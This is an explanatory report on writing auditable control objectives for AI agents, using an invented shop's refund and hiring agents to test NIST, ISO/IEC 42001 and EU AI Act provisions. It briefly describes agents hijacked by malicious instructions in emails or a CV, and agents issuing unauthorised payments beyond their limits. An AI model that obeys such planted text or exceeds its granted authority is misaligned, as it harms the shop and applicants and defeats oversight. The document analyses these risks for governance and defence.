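# Control objectives for autonomous AI agents in governance frameworks and certification schemes

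## What a control objective is, and what changes when an AI system acts

A control objective is a statement of the result that one or more safeguards must achieve, for example that only authorised staff can make payments. Auditors of company accounts and of information security have long worked with such statements. The organisation chooses the safeguards, and the auditor checks whether they achieve the result. Standards bodies and legislators have since written general frameworks and laws for artificial intelligence (AI), but it is an open question whether these supply objectives of the same kind. The question is hardest to answer for AI agents, which send emails and make payments themselves rather than only drafting or recommending them.

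The example here is a customer-service agent at an invented shop. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, issues refunds of up to $200 through a payment service, and can hand tasks such as tracing a lost parcel to a second agent. The agent is an ordinary one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists refunds and order changes among the typical actions of customer-service agents, and customer databases, email and payment gateways among the systems they connect to.

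### From objective to evidence

Suppose the owner's control objective is that no refund above $200 goes out unless a member of staff has approved it. A control is a specific measure, technical or organisational, that serves an objective. Here the shop could put a program between the agent and the payment service that holds any refund above the limit until a supervisor approves it. This is an approval gate, a point at which an action cannot go ahead until a person or a rule has allowed it. Evidence is whatever lets an outsider tell that the control exists, that it ran, and what effect it had. For the refund gate, that would be the program's settings, a log of requests and approvals, and the result of a test in which the assessor gets the agent to request a $250 refund and checks whether any money moves.

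Having one of these does not guarantee the next. The gate does not secure the objective if the agent also has a password to the payment service's website and can bypass the gate. A control can also work as designed and still let some harmful actions through. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) cites tests of ToolSafe, a safeguard that checks each tool call (a request by an agent to outside software, such as a payment service) before it goes ahead. Under attack, ToolSafe cut harmful calls by 65% on average, so roughly a third remained. An assessor who confirmed only that the shop had installed a similar safeguard would know that a control was in place, but little about whether the objective was met.

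Koch's paper, a preprint by an independent researcher, works out the whole chain for agents. He starts from what he calls governance objectives, a wide class that takes in bare values such as accountability. A control objective belongs at the narrow end of that class, where the result is definite enough to check. To get from there to something an engineer can build, he rewrites each candidate control as a list of seven parts, κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. The refund gate fills them like this:

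| Part | What it fixes | The refund gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | who acts | the refund agent |
| x | the kind of action | issuing a refund |
| r | the resource or outside effect at stake | the shop's money |
| φ | the condition to check | the amount is at most $200 |
| δ | the decision | allow if the condition holds, otherwise pass to a supervisor |
| ε | the evidence to produce | a log entry with order, amount, decision, approver and time |
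| o | the accountable owner | the head of customer service |

People tend to leave out the last two parts, but an auditor needs the log to reconstruct a disputed refund and an owner who is accountable for it.

Koch's example is a purchasing agent whose orders above EUR 5,000 need human approval. He says that the organisation chooses this amount and that no ISO or NIST document implies it. An international standard therefore can't reasonably be expected to supply the shop's figure of $200, but it could supply the wording around it.

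### Who must follow what, and who checks

The documents that might contain such sentences differ a good deal in their force.

| Instrument | Example | Who must follow it | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary framework | the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of NIST, the US standards agency | nobody, unless a contract or another rule demands it | by default only the organisation itself |
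| Law | the EU AI Act | everyone within its scope | public authorities, and for some products an independent body before sale |
| Management-system standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | organisations that adopt it, often because customers ask | an outside auditor, if the organisation wants a certificate |
| Product certification | a scheme that certifies a given agent | suppliers who want the certificate | an assessor who examines or tests the product |

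Certification is an assessor's written statement that an organisation or a product meets a standard, and it matters which of the two the statement covers. A management-system standard concerns how an organisation runs its processes. The shop could hold such a certificate, with a risk register and minutes of every review meeting, even if its refund program never compared amounts. Koch makes the general point that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework and still run an agent without meaningful controls on what it does in operation.

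The categories in the table can overlap. A buyer can make a voluntary framework binding by writing it into a contract. In Europe, standards committees are turning the AI Act's requirements into specifications that suppliers can implement, so a standard there can determine much of what suppliers do to comply with the law.

US agencies have used "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "AI" since an executive order of 29 September 2026, and the new term covers the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI systems and helps industry with voluntary standards, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

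Much of the recent work adapts general documents. A profile is a version of a general framework for one technology or use. An overlay is a set of security controls selected from an existing catalogue and adapted to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to write several overlays, with separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one standard to those of another.

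*Beyond Task Success* (2026), a review of work on evaluating and governing agents, identifies three questions about agents that the ISO standards and the AI RMF leave open: where to check an approval threshold, how to block an unsafe tool call, and what evidence to capture so that someone can replay a disputed action. Koch reaches a similar conclusion, but he worked from public summaries of the ISO standards and says his claims about what they omit are claims about those summaries. The gap is therefore plausible, but confirming it requires checking the standards themselves.

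### What counts as an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, with limited human supervision of each step. People usually contrast agents with chatbots, which work by exchanging messages with a user. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for information on how to secure agents, which it described as capable of "autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments" (quoted in FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*).

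Nannini and colleagues break the idea into five features, and the refund agent has all of them. It plans, splitting "deal with this complaint" into smaller tasks. It calls outside tools, in this case the order database and the payment service. It carries out the steps in between without asking anyone to approve each one. It changes things outside itself, such as a bank balance. It also adapts, so if a search by order number finds nothing, it may search by name instead. Nannini and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of degree, so an agent can qualify whether it needs a person to confirm every action or none.

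There is no internationally agreed definition of an AI agent, and the EU AI Act does not define "agent" either. Nannini and colleagues regard the Act's omission as deliberate, since the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture and its drafters wanted to avoid constant updates. They conclude that agents still meet every element of the Act's definition of an AI system.

ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI, has contained an entry for "AI agent" since 2022, which qualifies the claim that there is no agreed definition. The text, which the Slovenian standards body SIST (2026) reissued in July 2026, describes an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals". Read literally, that includes a thermostat. The definition contains nothing about tools, delegated authority or human supervision, so it is little help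 in deciding which of a company's systems need an agent's controls.

Nannini and colleagues expect an amendment to the standard to address the definition. This is probably not the first amendment, which covers generative AI, according to its title in iTeh Standards' *Information technology*. A second amendment entered the committee's work programme on 26 October 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 22989:2022/AWI Amd 2*, an entry in the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute (ISS). The entry does not include the amendment's subject, so its link to agents is an inference.

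### What acting adds to answering

If a shop's chatbot tells a customer that she is owed $150 when she is owed $50, the shop has a dispute to resolve. If its refund agent makes the same mistake, the money has already been paid out. The shop may recover the money with effort, but it can't recover an email that contained another customer's address. According to research Koch cites, this is why intervening before an action is often safer than filtering after it. He would place most live checks at the point where the agent sends a request to an outside tool. Review after that point can establish what happened and perhaps prevent the next case.

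The agent also acts with authority that belongs to somebody else. It uses the shop's credentials, and the payment service handles a refund request with valid credentials the same way whatever prompted it. The agent makes these requests partly in response to email from strangers. CAISI has tested agents for what it calls hijacking, in which an agent takes in data containing malicious instructions and follows them. Anyone who can write to the shop can attempt this. The standard precaution is least privilege, the rule that a system gets only the access its task needs. Under this rule, the agent can refund an existing order to the card that paid for it, and can do nothing else with the shop's account. Nannini and colleagues list the need to enforce this limit outside the generative model, where a persuasive email cannot change it, among the compliance problems specific to agents.

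An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. US agencies call it an "SI control incident" when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in The National Law Review, lists unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders among its examples.

Some harm comes from a sequence of actions rather than any single one. Suppose a customer writes in five times about one order and the agent refunds $180 each time. Each refund is below the limit, but together they total $900. The gate in the table above would allow all five, because its condition φ checks only one amount at a time. To prevent this, the gate would have to check the total refunded on the order, including the current request, so it would need a record of past refunds. Other harmful sequences are harder to specify in advance. Looking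 up an order is harmless and so is answering an email, but an agent that looks up one customer's order and then answers another customer's email may have disclosed where the first customer lives. Koch therefore asks whether a control can take account of partial sequences and accumulated state, or only of isolated prompts.

Delegation is passing a task, and the authority to do it, from a person to an agent or from one agent to another. Suppose the refund agent asks the second agent to trace a parcel, and the second agent finds it lost and issues a refund. It may be unclear whether the second agent had the authority to do so, and whether it has its own $200 or a share of the first agent's. If both agents use the same credentials, the payment service's records cannot show which of them acted, and the shop may be unable to say who ordered the refund. In Koch's list, the acting party a can be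 a human, an agent or a sub-agent, but the shop has to record that party separately at every handover.

Agent failures may also unfold faster than human responders can react, as participants warned at a NIST workshop on AI incidents attended by more than 400 people, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For example, a hypothetical agent that handles one email every ten seconds could issue 360 refunds an hour. At $200 each, that is $72,000 before a supervisor who checks hourly sees any of them. A shop might add a checkpoint, a review triggered by a threshold after some actions have already been taken. With a checkpoint at every fiftieth refund, up to $10,000 could go out before anyone looks. An approval gate on every refund would prevent any refund from going out unreviewed, but it would also remove most of the reason for having an agent. The choice between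 the two therefore matters, and a control objective that calls only for "human oversight" leaves it undecided.

### A test in two parts

An objective is agent-specific if it concerns actions, authority, delegation or stopping, and an assessor could not verify it by checking outputs alone. "The agent issues only refunds that its owner has authorised" is agent-specific, because an agent could write impeccable replies to customers and still send money to the wrong people. "Replies to customers are accurate and polite" is not, since an assessor can check it by reading the replies, and it would apply equally to a chatbot.

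"Outputs" here means what the system returns for a person to read, which excludes tool calls even though they are also text that a model produces. Even a full transcript of the tool calls would not show whose credentials they carried or what else those credentials would have allowed. *Mind the GAP*, a study cited by Koch, also provides some evidence that safety in a model's text does not reliably carry over to its tool calls.

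An objective is auditable if two assessors would look for the same evidence. "The agent is subject to appropriate human oversight" is about agents but isn't auditable, because one assessor might ask for staff training records and another for a stop button. "A member of staff can halt the agent, and any task it has handed on, within one minute" is both about agents and auditable, because both assessors would press the button and time how long the agent and any task it had handed on took to stop.

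An objective can fail the second part and still be important. One requirement for Koch's purchasing agent is that its ranking of suppliers stay fair, explainable and open to challenge. Koch judges this too open-ended for an automatic check and assigns it to periodic audits and human review. Two assessors could well disagree about what would prove that the agent meets this requirement, yet it may matter more to the suppliers than any spending limit. Koch also warns that rewriting a broad requirement until it is easy to audit may produce a misleading rule of thumb. For example, a shop can enforce its $200 limit perfectly even if that limit is far too high.

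## 2023–2024: what the NIST and ISO frameworks ask of systems that act

NIST released the AI RMF on 26 January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI. Few companies were running anything like the refund agent at the time. Both documents address AI systems in general, so how useful they are to the shop's auditor depends on how precisely they specify what a system may do.

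### The AI RMF's functions and subcategories

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to write a framework for AI risk. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and applies to every sector and use. Its core has four functions, each divided into categories and then subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
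| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | sets policies, roles, training and lines of responsibility | 6 | 19 |
| Map | establishes what the system is for, where it will run and whom it could affect | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | tests the system and monitors it in use | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | decides how to treat the risks and responds to incidents | 4 | 13 |

Each subcategory describes a condition that should hold. MAP 1.5, for example, reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented" in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the online edition of these lists. This resembles a control objective because it specifies a result and leaves the measures to the organisation. But the result usually concerns the organisation's records rather than the AI system. In the map function, 15 of the 18 subcategories call for something to be documented. A few subcategories in the measure function go further. Under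 MEASURE 2.6, the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, and that the system can "fail safely".

NIST says that the actions in the AI RMF core are not a checklist, so an auditor could not work through them as one. Users can choose the categories and subcategories that suit them. Two companies could therefore both truthfully say they use the framework while following largely different parts of it. Each organisation also decides how much risk is acceptable, unless a law or industry rule already sets the limit.

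A company can make its choices explicit in a target profile, which describes the outcomes it wants to reach, and compare it with a current profile, which describes how it manages AI now. An auditor could then hold the company to its own target. However, NIST prescribes no template for profiles, so the company decides how demanding the target is. In 2023 NIST also left for later any evaluation of whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

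### Scope, oversight and stopping

Four subcategories come closest to the concerns that agents raise.

Under MAP 3.3, the system's "targeted application scope is specified and documented" based on its capability and context. The shop could write that the agent may refund up to $200, on existing orders, to the card used for payment. It could also write just "customer service", which specifies a scope but gives an assessor no limit to test. MAP 3.3 doesn't require a gate to keep the agent within the documented scope.

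MAP 3.5 requires that "processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented" in line with the organisation's policies. It doesn't specify whether oversight must come before or after the agent acts, so the shop could comply by having a supervisor approve each large refund or read a sample of conversations once a month. In an appendix on how people and AI systems work together, NIST says that arrangements range from fully autonomous to fully manual and that some systems, such as models that improve video compression, may not need human oversight. This range is reasonable for a framework that covers both video compression and refunds, but the shop has to decide where its agent belongs on it.

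GOVERN 1.7 covers "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely". Retiring an agent takes more work than retiring a chatbot, which can do nothing once the shop takes it off its website. If the shop replaces the refund agent and forgets to cancel the old payment credentials, they still give access to the shop's money. A good procedure would include cancelling credentials and recalling tasks handed to the parcel-tracing agent. An assessor who knew agents would look for those steps, while another might accept a procedure for archiving data.

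MANAGE 2.4 is the most useful of the four. It calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. The mechanisms must be "in place and applied", so a written plan alone would not be enough. An assessor could reasonably ask to see the agent stopped. MANAGE 2.4 leaves the organisation to decide how quickly the agent should stop and whether the parcel-tracing agent must stop with it.

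The trigger in MANAGE 2.4 is weaker than the mechanism. The scope the shop wrote under MAP 3.3 determines whether the five refunds of $180 on one order are inconsistent with intended use. If the scope is "refunds of up to $200", the agent has arguably done as intended. The shop also learns of the inconsistency from outcomes, so with payments it finds out after at least some of the money has gone.

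Outside these four items, the AI RMF is more concrete about stopping a system. Its discussion of safety mentions real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down or modify systems that deviate from their expected function, and MEASURE 2.6 refers to response times for failures. An organization could combine these with MANAGE 2.4 to derive the earlier objective of a one-minute halt, but it would have to add the one-minute limit and the wording on delegated tasks itself.

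### What the Generative AI Profile added

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (July 2024) adapts the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) to systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including false content stated with confidence, leaks of personal data, and easier access to information about weapons. It suggests actions under selected subcategories of the AI RMF and gives each action an identifier that an organisation can cite.

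The profile mostly addresses what a system generates. Its working group concentrated on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (the record of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed). NIST limited the profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. One of the 12 risks, "Human-AI Configuration", concerns people who trust a system too much, avoid it without good reason or become emotionally attached to it, rather than the delegation of work to agents.

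Some of the additions matter for agents. Under GOVERN 1.7, the profile suggests protocols to ensure that systems "are able to be deactivated when necessary", which extends a subcategory about retirement to stopping a system in use. It also suggests considering what else depends on a system when retiring it, which could prompt the shop to check the parcel-tracing agent. The profile describes indirect prompt injection, the weakness that CAISI later tested in agents as hijacking. Researchers had already used it to steal data and run malicious code remotely. Under MAP 2.3, the profile suggests regular adversarial testing for manipulation and misuse.

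The profile suggests no actions for MAP 3.3 or MAP 3.5, where a shop would naturally record its refund limit and who approves exceptions. NIST explains that the profile covers only some subcategories and that it may add others later. The profile's actions on a system's outside connections again mostly concern content, while the shop would worry more about losing money. One action, for example, is to observe how the system interacts with external networks, "particularly where content provenance might be compromised".

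### ISO/IEC 42001 and its 38 controls

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the set of policies and routines by which an organisation directs its work with AI. An organisation that wants a certificate has to meet the requirements in clauses 4 to 10:

| Clause | Subject |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | the organisation's context and the scope of the management system |
| 5 | leadership, policy and responsibilities |
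| 6 | planning, including how to assess and treat risks |
| 7 | resources, competence and documents |
| 8 | operation, where the organisation carries out the plans |
| 9 | internal audit and management review |
| 10 | correction and improvement |

Annex A lists 38 controls under nine control objectives, which cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. An organisation need not adopt all 38. It assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs, compares them with Annex A, and justifies what it has included and left out in a statement of applicability. It may also add its own controls, and the shop could include its refund gate among them.

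The standard calls its objectives "control objectives", but they are broad. The one for the use of AI systems is essentially that the organisation uses them responsibly and in line with its own policies. This is much closer to what Koch calls a governance objective than to the shop's rule on large refunds. Four of the controls under these objectives apply most directly to agents.

The control on verification and validation requires the organisation to define its methods and criteria for testing a system. The shop might test whether the agent can send $250 past the gate, or whether its replies are polite. Both are validation measures, and the standard sets no pass mark for either.

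The ISO control on event logs requires the organisation to decide at which stages of a system's life to keep logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. This goes further than the AI RMF, which has no subcategory that calls for a record of a system's individual actions. However, the ISO control does not specify which events to log. A timestamped list of conversations would count as a log, but it would not show which of two agents sent a refund or who approved it.

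The control on intended use requires the organisation to ensure that people use the system as intended and in line with its documentation. The control's value for an agent depends on that documentation, much as MANAGE 2.4 depends on the scope written under MAP 3.3. The supplier control requires a process to ensure that what the organisation buys fits its approach to responsible AI. It would apply if the shop bought the parcel-tracing agent from another company, but it covers the relationship between the two businesses and would not determine what one agent may ask the other to do.

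### What the certificate means

ISO writes standards but leaves certification to independent bodies, which audit the organisation and issue the certificate, usually for three years with shorter audits in between. The certificate names the organisation and the scope of its management system. It means the auditors found a working system of policies, risk assessments, reviews and corrections within that scope.

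At the shop, an auditor would typically read the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, interview the head of customer service, and sample some records. If the shop had decided to test the refund gate every month, the auditor would look for the monthly results. If it had decided to test only the tone of replies, the auditor could ask whether that choice made sense given the risks, but the standard contains no figure or test that the auditor could use to overrule it. The auditor may well look at a live system too, but only as a sample of how the organisation works, and the certificate does not cover the agent's behaviour.

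A certificate is also limited by its scope. A retailer might certify the management system for its product-recommendation software but not for customer service. If the agent's supplier holds the certificate, it covers the supplier's processes but not the retailer's decision about which payment credentials to give the agent. A certificate is still useful to a customer because an outsider has checked that somebody is responsible for AI risks and that the organisation has a routine for finding and correcting failures. Without that routine, an organisation would probably be slow to notice a faulty gate.

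The Responsible AI Institute, a membership organisation that sells AI assessments, takes a similar view of ISO/IEC 42001 in *Are Today’s Governance Frameworks Ready for Agentic AI?* It considers the standard effective for defining roles and building a structured approach, but finds no practical guidance in it on limits to autonomous behaviour, which decisions an agent may make, or how to manage the delegation of authority within and between systems.

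### The two-part test applied

The table below applies the two-part test from the previous section to the wording of each item.

| Item | Agent-specific? | Auditable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GOVERN 1.7, retiring a system | Yes, it concerns stopping | Partly. Both would ask for a procedure, but perhaps only one would check for cancelled credentials |
| MAP 3.3, application scope | Only if the scope lists permitted actions | The document is, its enforcement is not |
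| MAP 3.5, human oversight | Only if the oversight covers actions | The document is, the quality of the oversight is not |
| MANAGE 2.4, deactivating a system | Yes, it concerns stopping | Partly. Both would look for a mechanism and an owner, with no agreed time limit |
| Generative AI Profile, deactivation protocols | Yes, it concerns stopping | Partly. "When necessary" is open to interpretation |
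| ISO/IEC 42001, verification and validation | Only if the tests cover tool calls | The test records are, the choice of tests is not |
| ISO/IEC 42001, event logs | Only if the logs record actions and authority | Partly. Both would ask for logs, perhaps with different entries |
| ISO/IEC 42001, intended use | Only if the documentation limits actions | Partly, depending on how exact the documentation is |
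| ISO/IEC 42001, suppliers | No, it concerns companies | Partly. Both would ask for the process, but might disagree about what a suitable supplier is |

Only the items on stopping a system are specific to agents as written, and even these lack a detail that an assessor would need. Whether most of the other items are specific to agents depends on what the organisation chooses to write.

### Do the documents mention agents?

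Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, claims that the words "agent" and "agentic" do not appear in the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU AI Act. This is correct for the AI RMF. Zenity's list does not include the Generative AI Profile, which uses "agent" in its section on weapons to refer to chemical and biological agents.

The claim about ISO/IEC 42001 rests on Zenity's own search. ISO sells the text, so readers can check the count less easily than they can with NIST's free document. The Responsible AI Institute criticises missing rules, not a missing word. The count is also less informative here because the standard takes its terminology from ISO/IEC 22989, which defines "AI agent". The EU AI Act has no such definition, which is a narrower claim than saying the word never occurs.

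The AI RMF does acknowledge AI that takes actions or makes decisions, contrary to Zenity's further claim that none of the three texts does. Its definition of an AI system, adapted from the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation) and ISO/IEC 22989, includes systems that generate "decisions influencing real or virtual environments" and operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Its appendix on human-AI interaction says that AI systems can make decisions autonomously. The framework also lists a system's interactions with other AI systems as a source of risk.

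The refund agent falls within the AI RMF. However, autonomy appears in the definition and the appendix but in none of the 72 subcategories, which an organisation would work through. A company could follow the framework from GOVERN 1.1 to MANAGE 4.3 without recording how much its system may do unasked.

### Whether neutral wording is enough

Defenders of technology-neutral wording can point out that NIST meant the AI RMF to suit any AI technology. A text written around the chatbots of early 2023 would have dated quickly, and one written around today's agents might too. Even the Responsible AI Institute, which finds the NIST framework incomplete, accepts that organisations can apply it to agents.

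A careful shop could use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to set many of the controls its agent needs, in a form an auditor could check. MAP 1.6 calls for system requirements and gives the example "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". The shop could add that the system shall issue no refund above $200 without approval, which is a full control objective. It could describe the approval process under MAP 3.5, test the approval step in realistic conditions under MEASURE 2.3, monitor the agent under MEASURE 2.4 and make someone responsible for stopping it under MANAGE 2.4.

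Suppose a second shop with the same agent writes that the system shall treat customers fairly, defines oversight as a monthly review of conversations, and measures the accuracy of replies. It too has filled in the subcategories, but its agent could still have unlimited access to the payment account. The framework's neutral wording allowed the first shop to write a good objective but does not require one. This may be acceptable for a company that uses the framework to organise its own thinking, but it is a serious weakness for anyone who has to compare the two shops or rely on a claim that they follow the AI RMF.

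Critics also argue that agents undermine the frameworks' methods for catching mistakes. Zenity says periodic audits and after-the-fact reviews come too late for systems that act as fast as agents do. The Responsible AI Institute adds that the existing frameworks lack a consistent way to define levels of autonomy, a clear approach to delegation, and tools to detect a system that gradually exceeds its limits. Both organisations sell services meant to fill such gaps, which is a reason to check their claims against the frameworks' texts.

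The AI RMF's omission of delegated authority is more serious than its omission of limits on action. Limits on action fit naturally under MAP 1.6 and MAP 3.3, though nobody has to use those subcategories to set them. Delegated authority has no natural place in the framework, which assigns responsibilities to "AI actors", meaning organisations and people, and whose third-party subcategories concern outside companies and their products. When the refund agent hands a lost parcel to another of the shop's own agents, no subcategory covers whose authority the second agent is using or how much of it.

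NIST directs readers of the AI RMF to its Cybersecurity Framework and other security guidance, which is a reasonable place to address questions of access. However, the security concerns that the AI RMF itself names are about outsiders attacking the system, for instance by corrupting its training data or stealing the model. They do not include what the system can reach with credentials its owner has given it.

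The frameworks partly cover evidence at the moment of action. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to keep logs while the system is in use, and a shop can design them to show the order, amount, agent and approver. The AI RMF provides for monitoring and tracking incidents, but an organisation could do both without being able to reconstruct a disputed refund.

Many companies and industry groups take a position between the two camps. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the responses to CAISI's request for information on agent security. Most commonly, respondents, including Amazon and Microsoft, wanted NIST to add profiles or overlays for agents to its existing frameworks rather than build a separate regime. By asking for additions, they concede that the frameworks' general wording is not enough by itself. Several groups had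 by then begun to draft extensions of the four functions.

### Revisions by late 2026

NIST said on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page in June 2026 that it was revising the AI RMF, and its online edition still described the new version as in progress in August. The work started early, as the original plan was for a formal review with public input no later than 2028. Agents may not be the main reason for the revision, since the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those removals would not affect the subcategories on scope or stopping. In April 2026 NIST also released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

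ISO/IEC 42001 appears to be unchanged since its first edition in December 2023. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so this one would be due for review by the end of 2028.

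## 2024–2026: the EU AI Act and US state laws applied to agents

Unlike the voluntary AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is legally binding and enforced with fines. It bans a short list of practices, sets detailed requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and requires little more than transparency for most others. The requirements an auditor can apply to an agent therefore depend first on how the Act classes it.

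### Classification by intended purpose

The Act puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system (or has one developed) and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. A system's class depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

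A system can be high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is either a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or a regulated product itself, such as a medical device, and the product needs an outside assessment. Under Article 6(2), it is high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in fields that include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

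Suppose the shop sets up a second copy of its refund agent's software to screen applications for warehouse jobs. The copy uses the same language model and the same program for calling tools, but it has access to the applicant database, a calendar and email instead of the payment service. It reads CVs, ranks the candidates, books interviews with the top candidates and sends rejections to the others. Nannini and colleagues list similar tasks for recruitment agents, except that the agents in their list only draft the rejections.

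Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates, so the second copy is high-risk. The first copy is not, because nothing in the annex covers answering complaints or paying refunds.

| | Refund agent | Job-screening agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class | not high-risk | high-risk |
| Openness | customers must know they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | the same if it chats with applicants; the employer must also inform applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them (Article 26) |
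| Risk management, logs, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | no requirement in the Act | Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15 |
| Assessment before sale or use | none | by the provider itself |
| Entry in the EU database | none | yes |

Data-protection law applies to both agents, and its rules on automated decisions matter more for the second.

The Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so a system's power to act does not put it in the high-risk class. The refund agent can pay out $72,000 in an hour but faces almost no requirements, because the Act is not meant to protect the shop from losing its own money. The job-screening agent would be high-risk even if it only produced a ranked list for a recruiter and never sent an email.

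A small change of purpose can determine whether either agent counts as high-risk. If the refund agent also decided which customers could pay in instalments, it would be judging their creditworthiness, which is a listed purpose. Article 6(3) exempts systems that have a listed purpose but pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. A copy that only booked interviews with people a recruiter had already chosen would have a good claim to this exemption. The copy that ranks applicants would not, because scoring applicants on their suitability is profiling, and the exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

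### Are agents high-risk as a class?

Under the Act, an agent is high-risk only if its purpose or the product it belongs to makes it so. Neither Article 6 nor Annex III mentions autonomy or tool use as a ground for classification. The text therefore supports no general rule about agents, although some papers treat them all as high-risk and others hold that most fall outside the high-risk rules.

Most of the agents that companies deploy probably fall outside the Act's high-risk category. In the taxonomy by Nannini and colleagues, recruitment agents are high-risk outright, finance agents are high-risk if they assess creditworthiness, and coding and sales agents are mainly subject to the transparency duties. But the taxonomy doesn't show how many agents are in each category. Those who call agents high-risk are right that planning, tool use and unsupervised steps can make an existing risk worse.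 The Act takes account of this after classification, when the provider of a high-risk system has to match its safeguards to the system's autonomy.

If the sales material for an agent sold for any office task mentions hiring, the provider has given the agent a high-risk purpose. If the instructions rule out hiring, a customer who uses the agent for hiring anyway takes on the provider's duties, as explained below. If the agent is advertised for "everything" with no exclusions, the definition of intended purpose doesn't clearly settle which company is responsible.

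### What the high-risk requirements mean for a fast agent

If the shop receives 2,000 applications and the agent handles one every ten seconds, the agent finishes in under six hours. A recruiter who spent three minutes on each would need 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. If the shop wants the agent for its speed, nobody will read most of the applications before the agent acts on them.

**Article 9** requires the provider to run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider has to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. For the job-screening agent, the risks would include an applicant who hides an instruction in white text on a CV ("rank this candidate first") and a ranking that disadvantages older applicants. The agent's speed is also a risk,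 because if it wrongly rejects one applicant in twenty, it will have wrongly rejected 18 people by the end of the first hour. An error-rate threshold is therefore incomplete without a limit on how many people the agent can affect before somebody checks.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider should begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This is good advice, and an auditor could check the inventory against the agent's actual connections. However, Article 9 does not mention an inventory. The provider also chooses the metrics, so two auditors would both check that thresholds were set before testing, but they might disagree about whether the thresholds were strict enough.

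Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and support monitoring by the provider and deployer. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. With a fast agent, the log is often the only record of what happened, so the deployer needs to be able to find out from it why the agent rejected a given applicant.

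Article 12 of the Act lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, but not for agents. The biometric list includes the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. An auditor could insist that an agent's logs serve the article's stated purposes, but would have to argue that those purposes require an entry for each tool call. The article contains nothing about recording whose authority the agent used.

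**Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe halt. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

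This does not appear to require a person to approve every rejection. Article 14 creates an approval gate for remote biometric identification by generally forbidding the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. It sets no such gate for other high-risk systems, which implies that less oversight can be enough for them.

How useful it is to be able to reverse an agent's output depends on the action. A shop that uses an agent to screen job applicants can cancel an interview booked by mistake. It can also apologize for a wrongful rejection, but the applicant may have taken another job by then, so reversing the decision helps little. One sensible design would let the agent book interviews freely but hold rejections until a recruiter has examined the batch. A recruiter who clicks through 2,000 names as fast as the agent does adds nothing, so the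 shop would also need to show how many cases she opened and how often she overruled the agent. Another assessor might accept a daily sample and a working stop button, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows for both views.

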